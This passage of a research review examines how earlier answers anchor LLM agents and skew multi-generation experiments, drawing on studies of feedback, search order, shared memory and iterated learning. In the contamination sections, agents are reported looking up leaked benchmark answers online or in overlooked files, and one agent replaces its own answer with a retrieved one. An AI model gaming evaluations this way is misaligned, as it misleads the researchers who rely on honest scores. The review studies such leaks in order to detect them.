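Even if a model usually returns one of the six timetables, it may not rule out the other five. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, answers concentrated heavily on the default, but an alternative still gained 33 points once it had appeared in the conversation. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a high baseline share for one answer will prevent another from influencing the results once it appears in the conversation.

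The evidence on whether written reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. In tests by Huang and colleagues, anchors had a clear effect on 22% and 25% of questions for the two models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 27–61% for the other nine models. But these models also differ in size and training. Telling two ordinary models to think carefully did not reduce the share of anchored questions. A two-stage prompt, which had the model set its own standard before it answered, cut the share from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but left it at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

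Step-by-step reasoning can even make the shift larger. It increased the fall in scores from 0.43 to 0.63 points on the summary that GPT-4.1 graded, but made no clear difference on the compliance labels. The warning to ignore earlier evaluations failed on the summary but helped on the compliance labels, where it reduced the excess for the random wrong label from 7.3 points to 0.9. Neither instruction can be relied on for a new task without first being tested on it.

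Training is another option. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes and rewarded them for answering correctly anyway. In later tests with such mistakes, these models were on average 43–60% more accurate than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes. But they did not become reliably better at correcting their own errors over several attempts, which suggests that resisting a planted answer and solving a problem after failing it are different skills.

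### Reasons for doubt

Most of these experiments could show only harm, because the planted answers were wrong or random and a model that gave them any weight did worse. In ordinary use, a colleague's answer or an earlier evaluation is often right. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tell the judges the earlier scores were random, and point out that seeing earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. A model that had learned to rely on useful information would look biased in such a test.

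Models do not accept every answer, however often it is repeated. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues repeated a single assertion up to 1,000 times before a question, without adding any evidence. They proved that the model's internal state approaches a fixed limit as repetitions increase. The proof covers a common type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In tests on six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the state in most layers had nearly stopped changing by 1,000 repetitions. The limit favours the asserted answer for some questions, but when it favours the model's original answer, no amount of repetition will change that answer.

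This seems to conflict with the results of Nam and colleagues, in which more copies of a mistake reduced accuracy more. In three small models, one earlier mistake reduced accuracy by 10–42% and five reduced it by 24–62%. The two findings are compatible if the influence grows over the first few copies and then levels off, which would also fit Temkit's finding that fifty verdicts have no more effect than five. But the tasks and models differ too much to say where the influence levels off.

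The more serious doubt concerns experimenters' choices. Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications also varied how the anchor reached the model, what the question was about and how the analysis treated outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed a human-like effect and present them as a robustness check. Huang and colleagues' data processing raises the same concern. Besides taking absolute values, they dropped the highest and lowest 15% of estimates and capped the index at 1. Each step is defensible, but together they hide reverse anchoring and make extreme values look moderate. An average index is therefore weak evidence about a new experiment, which needs its own runs with and without the earlier answer.

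### Telling anchoring from sensible updating

How far an agent should move toward an earlier answer depends on how reliable the source of that answer is. Suppose a question has four options, and an agent gives option A a 20% chance of being correct before learning that its predecessor chose A. If the predecessor is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it would choose A with probability 0.7 if A is correct and 0.1 if another option is. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds on A by the ratio of these probabilities, 7, which raises A from 20% to 64%. If the predecessor had picked at random, the ratio would be 1 and A should stay at 20%. A rise is anchoring only if it goes beyond 64% with the first predecessor or 20% with the random one.

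An agent's final choice is too crude a measure for this comparison. Once A is the most likely option, a sensible agent may choose it every time, so its repeat rate would jump to 100% even though its confidence in A had risen only to 64%. Experimenters would have to record the probability the agent assigns to each option.

The calculation also assumes that the predecessor's errors are independent of the agent's own, which is often false. GPT-4.1 made 66% of the earlier classifier's mistakes without seeing them, and agents running on the same model probably share even more. A predecessor that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent adds less information, so a sensible agent should change its answer less than the formula implies.

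An experimenter could vary the reliability of the earlier answer's source and tell the agent how reliable it is. Sensible updating should shrink as reliability falls and disappear when the earlier answer is no better than a random pick, whereas anchoring would persist. Owusu and colleagues tested four models with an irrelevant slot-machine number, which is close to a random pick, and it still shifted the answers of all four.

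Repeating a reply adds no evidence that it is correct, unlike agreement among independent agents. The growing harm that Nam and colleagues observed as they repeated a mistake is therefore hard to justify as updating on evidence. If anything, a user who keeps asking the same question is a hint that the earlier replies were wrong.

Varying the earlier answer also shows whether the agent responds to its content. A judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should react differently to 1.0 and 3.9. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 reacted to the presence of an earlier evaluation but not to its content. It usually gave a score of 5 when it saw no earlier evaluation. When it saw one, it gave a score that began with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

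Puzzles allow a more direct check, because an agent can test an earlier answer for itself. In the courier puzzle, it only has to confirm that each of the five couriers has a separate slot that the rules allow. If agents given a note with an invalid timetable return that timetable more often than agents without the note, some of them have copied an answer that a quick check would have ruled out.

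## Where agents meet earlier answers

In the courier experiment, the agent is meant to get the earlier answer from the note, but an agent can also find one in its own history, in search results, in a shared memory or in what its model learned during training. These sources differ in what they store and in how much of it the later agent sees.

### The agent's own history

An agent usually keeps a transcript of what it has done. When an action fails, the software around the model adds the action and the error message to the transcript, and the model reads both before its next step. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this feedback made six small instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) more likely to repeat the failed action, even though the error message should discourage it.

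Gumaan gave every model the same failed actions, each made by putting a typical mistake into a correct action, such as leaving out an argument in a call to a software tool. When the models chose among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the transcript recorded the failure. When the models wrote their most probable next action, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. The effect was the same size per token in a second experiment, in which the models repaired short programs.

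To test whether the models had simply misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of it. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

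Deleting the failed attempt multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6. A model that always writes its most probable action will repeat that action if it reads the same text again. Researchers who clear an agent's history between attempts at a puzzle can expect a similar result, with the agent returning to its default answer.

The effect of the call's text weakened as the models grew, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested a related problem in much stronger models. They gave agents a question that took several searches to answer, along with a history of either ten unsuccessful search steps or ten neutral steps of the same form and length. The rate of changing strategy was 4 to 17 percentage points lower after the unsuccessful steps in seven models and 64 points lower in Qwen3-Next.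 MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

Describing the failed work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. Nam and colleagues' results on planted mistakes did depend on the supposed source, so ownership may matter only for some behaviours.

### Search results

An agent with limited time may never get past the first search result. Xiao and Yu studied this in small fictional worlds, so that agents could not know the answers beforehand. Each world had 19 to 29 very short documents. The first page of results always contained one document that supported the correct answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one neutral document. The two conditions differed only in the order of the correct-answer and wrong-answer documents. Agents had three tool calls for searching and opening documents, and then had to answer.

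In nine of the ten models, placing the wrong document first raised the share of runs in which the agent adopted the wrong answer by 8 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, the direction of the effect is uncertain because some responses were missing. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. However, agents in that version also didn't have to choose what to open, so the comparison doesn't show that searching itself caused the effect.

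When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the correct answer in 58 runs and never adopted the wrong answer in those runs. In the 142 runs where it did not open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document supporting the correct answer in 181 runs but still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them. Making agents read more would probably help Claude Opus 5 much more than MiniMax M2.5.

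An answer suggested before the search can also change what the agent looks for. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user proposed a wrong answer at the start. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models and barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were also 41 and 56 points less likely, respectively, to retrieve any evidence against the suggestion. A wrong answer in an inherited note could similarly lower accuracy by keeping an agent from retrieving evidence against it.

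### Documents from an earlier team

*When Context Hurts* (Vigraham, 2026) tested documents longer than a courier note on ten software design tasks. A team of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, first worked on a task. A second team then attempted the same task after receiving one item from the first team's work: its full transcript, a list of its decisions, a design document, its rejected options or its finished code. For comparison, some teams received nothing and others received an unrelated document. Each combination ran 20 times, and a model judge counted how many of the task's known design questions each team discussed.

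One task was to build a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a program accepts. Teams without a document discussed only 3% of the design questions, because they went straight to the standard solution. Every kind of document raised that share. It reached 70% with the rejected options, 59% with the transcript and, oddly, 39% with the unrelated document. On a task about managing applications across a cluster of computers, the documents lowered the share, from 48% to 26% with the transcript and to 33% with the code.

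Vigraham concludes that documents help teams that would otherwise settle on one solution and hinder teams that would have explored anyway. The paper reports a correlation of −0.82 between a task's coverage without documents and the documents' effect. This correlation depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. Calculated from the published averages for transcripts, it is −0.83 across all ten tasks but only −0.29 without the rate limiter. The only other significant increase in coverage came from the list of decisions on a single task. The evidence for narrowing is broader, since transcripts significantly reduced coverage on five tasks and code on four.

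So a note could make answers to the courier puzzle more varied. If agents without notes nearly always return the default timetable, almost any extra text might lead some of them to answer differently, and the repeat rate could fall below its baseline. But Vigraham measured what teams discussed, and a team can discuss many options and still choose the usual one.

### Other agents in a discussion

Agents that work side by side can see one another's answers directly. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent first answered alone, ranking five diseases and giving each a probability. In each of five further rounds, it saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, and could revise its answer. The researchers ran 90 discussions, 30 on each of three models.

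If agents only moved towards their neighbours' opinions, no disease could ever end up with a higher probability than the most confident agent gave it at the start. In practice, the probability of the correct disease sometimes rose above that limit. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a second pull, towards a belief that the agent never states:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (hidden belief − old opinion).

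Here α is the strength of the neighbour's influence and β is the strength of the agent's own belief. The paper uses "anchor" for the hidden belief, which is nearly the opposite of an earlier answer that pulls an agent away from its own view.

They estimated these quantities from some runs and used them to predict changes of opinion in other runs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the equation explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for versions without a hidden belief. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than the simpler versions, and for gpt-oss-20b, it did much worse than predicting the average change every time. The hidden belief is therefore well supported for only one of the three models.

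Group agreement can be hard to interpret, because three agents that end on the same timetable may each have drifted towards their shared default without copying anyone. Experimenters could test this by asking each agent to reconsider five times without showing it a neighbour's answer.

### Stored memory

Some agents save a record of each finished task and retrieve the most similar records when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned routes for a self-driving car and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

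Some of this is to be expected, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. It is more informative to compare versions of the same agent that started from the same records but stored different outputs. The patient-records agent was 13% accurate when it stored everything it produced, 17% when it added nothing, and 39% when it stored only outputs that matched the correct answer. The driving agent showed the same pattern, with 32% accuracy when it stored everything, 41% when it added nothing, and 51% when it stored only correct outputs. The differences for the network agent were small. Agents evidently reuse stored mistakes as well as correct outputs.

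A repeated puzzle is the extreme case, because the new task is identical to a stored one. Xiong and colleagues removed duplicates from the patient-records tasks, so their results only suggest what would happen with an exact repeat. But a memory that keeps only correct outputs would hold a correct answer once one agent had solved the puzzle, and every later agent could look it up.

Other memories store general rules that an agent has drawn from its records. A wrong rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent still has records of the actions the rule led it to take and can draw the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their direct evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove it. They also tested three models on three benchmarks,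 using records alone and records with rules. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

Their own method writes new guidance for each task and then discards it, but it keeps the records, which may still reflect bad guidance. The same problem arises when an experimenter deletes an inherited timetable from memory but keeps the records of runs that used it.

### Answers left within reach

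Carry-over is any effect of an earlier run on a later run that the analysis treats as separate. It can happen without a note. If an agent in the no-notes arm of the courier experiment saves its timetable in a folder that the next agent can open, the next agent effectively has a note. Experimenters can also leave answers where agents can find them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described several cases from its own evaluations in late 2025. In one, agents found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file that the evaluators had overlooked.

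CAISI also found agents looking up solutions on the internet, though rarely. On 40 hacking puzzles, its review found three successful cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. On 498 programming tasks, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI cautions that its review may have missed cases. The models it examined are also now old.

Search agents come across answers more often. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three widely used question sets. For about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one it had retrieved, then gave the retrieved one.

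Questions with leaked answers might also be easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Blocking one site can't stop every leak, since papers, blogs and other copies may contain the same questions. Han and colleagues also warn that published search logs can spread test answers further. A log from one experiment could turn up in the search results of the next. In *Import AI 472*, Clark reports a case in which agents on a web task pooled their answers publicly.

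In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three grades of leak that occurred when agents searched for answers to six sets of medical questions. In the mildest, the search results include a link to a site that hosts the test or similar exam material. In the next, the agent reads the question or its source text without the answer, and in the most serious it also reads the answer. On MedMCQA, the worst-affected set, the agent they studied most closely found the question and answer together for nearly a quarter of the questions.

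Only the full leak made a consistent difference. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct in 19% of cases at the step where the leaked answer appeared and in 79% at the next step. The first figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a step without a working answer as wrong. When the agent found only the question, the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 26%, but such partial leaks were often associated with worse results on other measures.

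Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. It could already answer nearly all the questions without searching, so the leak could add very little.

### Answers absorbed in training

Agents that run on the same fixed model can't pass answers to one another through training. But if researchers publish a puzzle and later give it to a newer model, that model's training data may include the puzzle, its answer or the facts behind it.

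*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much models already know by taking away their tools. BrowseComp questions are supposed to need long web searches, yet the best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them from memory within four attempts. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of these.

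The new questions were no harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the old ones. With web search, the models still scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another set built on recent facts, likewise reports accuracy below 11% without tools.

A model can answer from memory without having seen the test in training, because it may just know the relevant facts. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that each model generation learns more of what a fixed test requires. Its scores without tools are consistent with this, rising from 19.7% to 25.5% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 21.3% to 23.3% between GLM 5.0 and 5.1. But two small rises are weak evidence, and they don't show whether the models gained broader knowledge or memorised answers.

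A model that has absorbed an answer may still fail to give it after searching. When the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answers from the search tool, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The model could often produce the correct answer before it searched, but not afterward.

The courier puzzle involves no facts about the world, so training would matter mainly if someone had published the puzzle with a solution.

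### What to look for in the logs

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes answers an agent learns in training from answers it finds during a run. Puzzle writers can keep a puzzle out of training data, but they can't guarantee what an agent will find in someone else's experiment. Researchers therefore have to check each run, using a log of what the agent read as well as what it wrote. They can see from the log that an answer reached the agent, but they usually need another set of runs without the answer to tell whether it changed anything.

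| Route | What to look for in the log | Runs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | An earlier action or answer in the text the model read just before repeating it | Replace the earlier attempt with a description of what went wrong |
| Search results | The order of the results, which ones the agent opened, and where the answer first appears | Change the order |
| Notes and documents | A complete or partial solution in the supplied text | Supply an unrelated text of the same length |
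| Other agents | Whose answers the agent saw, and the round in which its own answer changed | Ask it to reconsider without showing it the others' answers |
| Stored memory | Which records the agent retrieved, whether they contain the answer, and which runs produced them | Start with an empty memory |
| Web and test environment | Pages or files that contain both the puzzle and its answer | Block the source or remove the file |
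| Training | A correct answer in the agent's reasoning before it has read anything relevant, which is only a hint | Remove the tools, and try a newly written puzzle |

A simple text search catches some leaks. *Agent2World* (2025), a system in which one agent searches the web for background material, compared everything that agent retrieved with the reference solutions. It looked for shared runs of ten words or symbols and found none in 50 tasks. This works for long programs, but would miss a courier timetable, which is only five names. A researcher would have to search for each of the six valid timetables in every format an agent might use. The search would have to cover only text from outside the agent, because the agent's own reasoning would cause false positives.

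Checking longer logs requires a reader that can recognise a paraphrase. CAISI recommends using language models, because checking a few logs by hand can miss rare events. In CAISI's tool, three models read each log and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that something improper happened. An average of 5 or more counts as a detection. People then confirmed the successful cases that the tool reported. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to find leaked answers. On one set of medical questions, the model raised no false alarms but missed about one in six of the leaks that people had marked.

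Angulo and colleagues point out that telling an agent not to look for answers cannot replace these checks, because the result would then depend on whether the agent being tested obeys. They propose publishing each score with a record of the leaks that researchers checked for, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. If an experiment saved only the final timetables, the correct entry would be "unknown" for every route in the table.

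## When copying looks like learning across generations

If each agent in a chain leaves its answer for the next, the success rate on a single puzzle can rise from generation to generation even though no agent gets better at solving it. A short calculation shows how large the rise can be and what it depends on.

### A chain that improves without learning

Suppose an agent working alone solves a puzzle with probability s = 0.3 in every generation. From the second generation on, each agent sees its predecessor's answer before it starts. It copies a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability w. If it doesn't copy, it ignores the answer and solves the puzzle with probability s.

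Let p be the probability that one generation's answer is correct. The next agent inherits a correct answer with probability p, and then succeeds either by copying it or by solving the puzzle afresh, which contributes p[c + (1 − c)s]. With probability 1 − p it inherits a wrong answer, and then succeeds only if it rejects that answer and finds a correct one, which contributes (1 − p)(1 − w)s. Together:

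p(next) = p[c + (1 − c)s] + (1 − p)(1 − w)s.

The table gives the success rate when agents copy 90% of correct answers (c = 0.9) and none, half or 90% of wrong ones.

| Generation | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 38% | 30% |
| 3 | 61% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 68% | 50% | 30% |
| 8 | 79% | 61% | 30% |
| Long run | 81% | 68% | 30% |

With w = 0, success rises quickly and then levels off, like a learning curve. But a generation 8 agent attempting the puzzle without a note would still succeed only 30% of the time.

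Setting p(next) equal to p gives the long-run odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × (1 − w) / (1 − c).

The last factor is the rate at which agents reject wrong answers divided by the rate at which they reject correct ones. When w = 0, agents reject every wrong answer and one correct answer in ten, so the factor is 10 and the odds go from 3:7 to 30:7, or 81%. When w = 0.9, they reject both kinds equally often, so the odds stay at 3:7. However often agents copy, success rises only if they copy correct answers more often than wrong ones.

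The difference in copying rates can be small. If agents copy 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, the factor is again 10 and success again tends to 81%, but it reaches only 42% by generation 8. If agents instead copy every correct answer and no wrong one, the first correct answer persists through the rest of the chain. Success in generation 8 is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, the same as for a single agent with eight independent attempts and a reliable checker.

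The average is flat at w = 0.9, but individual chains differ widely. Agents copy the answer they inherit nine times out of ten, so each chain tends to keep the same answer for about ten generations at a time. All eight agents would be correct in 18% of chains and all eight wrong in 57%. Without copying, these figures would be less than 0.01% and 6%. A team that ran only one chain could easily conclude that the notes worked perfectly or that they were useless.

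### What makes copying selective

Feedback is the most obvious cause, since an agent has good reason to keep an answer that a checker accepted and abandon one it rejected. Even without feedback, an agent that often fails to solve the courier puzzle may still recognise a wrong timetable, because checking a timetable is easier than finding one. The first generation could check timetables too, so later agents doing so does not show that they have learned anything.

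Experimenters can make the copying selective even when the agents copy correct and incorrect answers alike. Suppose each generation has two agents, each agent copies 90% of the answers it inherits, and the experimenters pass on a correct answer whenever at least one agent has produced it. An individual agent's success rate then rises from 30% in the first generation to 49% in the second and 61% in the eighth.

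Studies of cultural evolution often build in selection of this kind. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which recipients gained two units for every unit a donor gave up. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. Selection for wealth was the same in both, so it cannot fully explain the rise in cooperation among Claude agents. Their strategies also became more intricate, which plain copying would not produce.

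To tell copying from learning, experimenters can look separately at agents whose predecessors failed. In the calculation with w = 0, these agents succeed 30% of the time in every generation. If agents had reached 68% success in generation 4 by learning how to solve the puzzle, those with failed predecessors should have done much better than 30%.

This check has two weaknesses. A failed attempt may still leave useful partial progress, which would raise the rate without any general learning. If the experiment pools several puzzles, most of the chains still failing late will be those with the hardest puzzles, which would lower the rate.

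### Drift towards what agents already favour

Agents do not always copy exactly, and the changes they make are systematic. Research on iterated learning uses transmission chains, in which each learner infers something from the previous learner's output. If the information is incomplete or unclear, learners fill the gaps with their own expectations, called a prior. Over many generations, these expectations can outweigh whatever the first learner passed on.

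The same thing can happen with timetables. Suppose agents give a default answer in 65% of fresh attempts, but the experimenters start a chain with a different timetable. Each agent copies the timetable it inherits 90% of the time and otherwise solves the puzzle afresh. The probability of returning the default is 6.5% for the first agent to read the planted timetable, 34% for the seventh and 57% for the twentieth. Copying slows the rise, but the probability still approaches 65% in the long run, whatever the starting timetable.

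Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, combined this drift with a search for better solutions. In their model, a design changes from one generation to the next by

a step towards a higher score + λ × (prior mean − inherited design) + noise.

The prior mean is the design people expect before they have seen one. The strength of its pull is λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²), where σ² measures how unclearly people perceive the inherited design and δ² how wide a range of designs they find plausible. The pull is therefore strong when transmission is poor or expectations are narrow. On a problem with a single smooth peak, the chain settles on average at

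prior mean + β × (best design − prior mean),

where β lies between 0 and 1. Unless β is 1, the chain stops short of the best design, however many generations it runs.

The experiment tested this with 1,250 people in chains of ten. Participants set the width and length of a virtual arrowhead, and the design earned a score. Each person saw the previous design briefly and rebuilt it from memory. In one condition the task ended there, and the average design, about 103 pixels wide and 108 long, served as an estimate of the prior mean. In the other four conditions, participants then tried four variations and saw their scores. These four conditions differed only in where the best design lay. Scores averaged 950 when the best design was closest to the estimated prior mean and 856 when it was furthest away, with no clear improvement after the third generation. The regression estimates indicate that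 designs settled about a third of the way from the prior mean to the best design.

So a chain can do well because its members already happen to favour the right answer. If the first agent attempts the puzzle without a note, the chain starts from the model's own preferences, so drift matters less than it would if the chain started from something else, such as a planted answer or a text written by a person.

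Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, running populations of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which descended from a two-sentence prompt the researchers wrote. When an agent dropped out, Claude created a replacement by rewriting a surviving agent's prompt. The numbers changed every round, so agents could inherit instructions but not answers.

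In one market, wrong answers cost agents money, bankrupt agents dropped out, and replacements descended from the most profitable agents. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, agents paid for each token they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but it was about half as large as the rise in the first market.

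A plausible explanation is that Claude tends to elaborate when it rewrites a short prompt, and that more elaborate prompts lead agents to show more working. That would be drift towards the kind of prompt the rewriting model tends to produce, without any selection. Without the neutral condition, readers would naturally have credited the whole 57-point rise to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes had no such condition, so part of the change in cooperation could also have come from how models rewrite strategies.

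### Testing what inherited material contributes

A curve that rises across generations compares late agents with early ones. Giving late agents the same task with and without what their predecessors left is more informative. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this with 26 series of office-style tasks for personal assistants. In most series, early sessions contain something worth keeping, such as a user's preference, a procedure for sorting support tickets or a correction to an old fact. Later sessions start with an empty conversation and test whether the agent uses the saved information. Both conditions use the same prompts, tools and grading, and differ only in whether the agent can open what it saved.

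In the Hermes agent framework, access to saved material raised seven models' later scores by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each series includes control sessions that remove the earlier information, add irrelevant information, or supply an outdated fact or a wrong procedure. Xue and colleagues count a gain as evidence of improvement through experience only if it exceeds what these controls can explain.

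In all seven models, saved material helped more with recalling facts (gains of 0.23 to 0.37) than with repeating procedures (0.03 to 0.19). An agent can recall a preference just by looking it up, but it has to apply a procedure to a new batch of tickets. Saved material seems to have helped more where copying was enough, though the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways. The researchers used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the tasks and then tested both models on them, which could have affected the results for those two models.

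Equal gains can also arise in different ways. When both frameworks ran on MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and a rival called nanobot gained 0.13 each. But Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57 on a measure of whether the logs show the agent saving the right information, retrieving it and applying it correctly. Such logs can show that an agent followed these steps, but they can't show that it needed to. Xue and colleagues suggest deleting or corrupting a saved item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the courier experiment, that would mean removing only the timetable from a note.

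Another approach is to separate test questions that overlap with earlier ones from those that don't. In *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied rules that adjust an agent's memory search as it answers a series of questions. The simplest rule lowers a memory's priority each time the search returns it, so that later searches are more likely to return other memories. On 1,527 questions about ten long conversations, the rule raised the average share of relevant passages found by a keyword search from 51.9% to 53.4%.

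The gain was 2.1 percentage points on the 788 questions that shared no supporting passage with an earlier question, but only 0.9 on the 739 that did, which is evidence against the gain coming from familiarity with repeated passages. A more selective rule, in which a trained model chose which memories to penalise, showed the reverse pattern. It gained 0.9 points on the questions without shared passages and 1.3 on those with them, and only the second gain was clearly above zero. The two rules had similar overall gains, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

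The split concerns shared passages, but experimenters could similarly divide puzzles by whether their answers had already appeared in the chain. This isn't possible when a chain works on only one puzzle, because every agent after the first generation is working on a puzzle the chain has already attempted.

### Lessons that record luck

A note that contains a general lesson instead of an answer can also preserve an accident, though it may look like better evidence of learning. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 routine tasks, each with two tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80–93% of at least 180 earlier runs and the other in 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose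 a tool for the next run.

Across eleven models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% both when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and when the lesson came from a successful run. Every observation about the tools in the lesson was already in the log or the reported result, so the lesson changed decisions without adding evidence.

Chance successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, sessions given the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for sessions given an irrelevant note. In the chain calculation, this means that chance failures lowered c by making agents abandon good choices, but chance successes hardly raised w by making them keep bad ones. The long log probably helped agents avoid keeping the worse tool, and agents in a chain often have no comparable log.

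Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about four times as large when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

The instructions for writing lessons also affected the rate. The original instructions were different for successes and failures, and asked for recovery procedures after a failure. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for both outcomes and allowed the writer to report that nothing needed to change, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Noisy feedback can therefore do more damage when agents have to draw a lesson from every failure.

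### When inherited notes make agents worse

Notes can also make a model fail problems it could solve without them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. They selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with 100% accuracy without notes. They then gave the model the correct solutions, had it rewrite its notes after each puzzle, and tested it on the same 19. By the tenth round of rewriting, accuracy had fallen to 52.6%, or 10 of 19. The paper's text reports the accuracy as 54%, and its abstract mistakenly reports 54% as the failure rate.

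The fall in accuracy seems to come from rewriting the memory piece by piece, so that each new version builds on the errors of the last. Bad experience can't explain it, because every solution the model received was correct. GPT-5.4 hadn't simply solved the puzzles by luck, either. When it wrote the memory from all 19 solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

The drop from 100% is nevertheless an unusually stark case. The researchers also tested 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Average accuracy on these fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds, which is still a large drop, and 13 of the puzzles remained unsolved in all ten runs.

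The chain formula as it stands can't produce a fall from 100%, because it assumes that correct answers reach the next agent intact. Suppose instead that rewriting turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability m. An agent that always succeeds on its own (s = 1) then fails only when it reads a wrong answer and copies it, so

p(next) = 1 − w[1 − p(1 − m)].

Even agents that could solve every task without notes get worse if they trust unreliable ones. If one in ten correct answers becomes wrong in the notes, and agents copy 80% of the wrong answers they find there, success falls from 100% to 92%, then to 86%, and eventually levels off near 71%. The memories in the experiment contained general lessons as well as solutions, so the formula only illustrates how small errors can accumulate.

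In a longer series of ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.4 reached 77% accuracy when its memory kept the worked examples unchanged, 64% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 43% when it had to rewrite the memory after every example. This makes copying hard to separate from learning, because the most useful memory preserved complete solutions. But the advantage of worked examples may not come from copying, since a model can also infer a method from an example.

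The length of an experiment can also affect whether the agents appear to learn. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memories for 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. If the experiment had stopped when each model peaked, both would have appeared to improve steadily.

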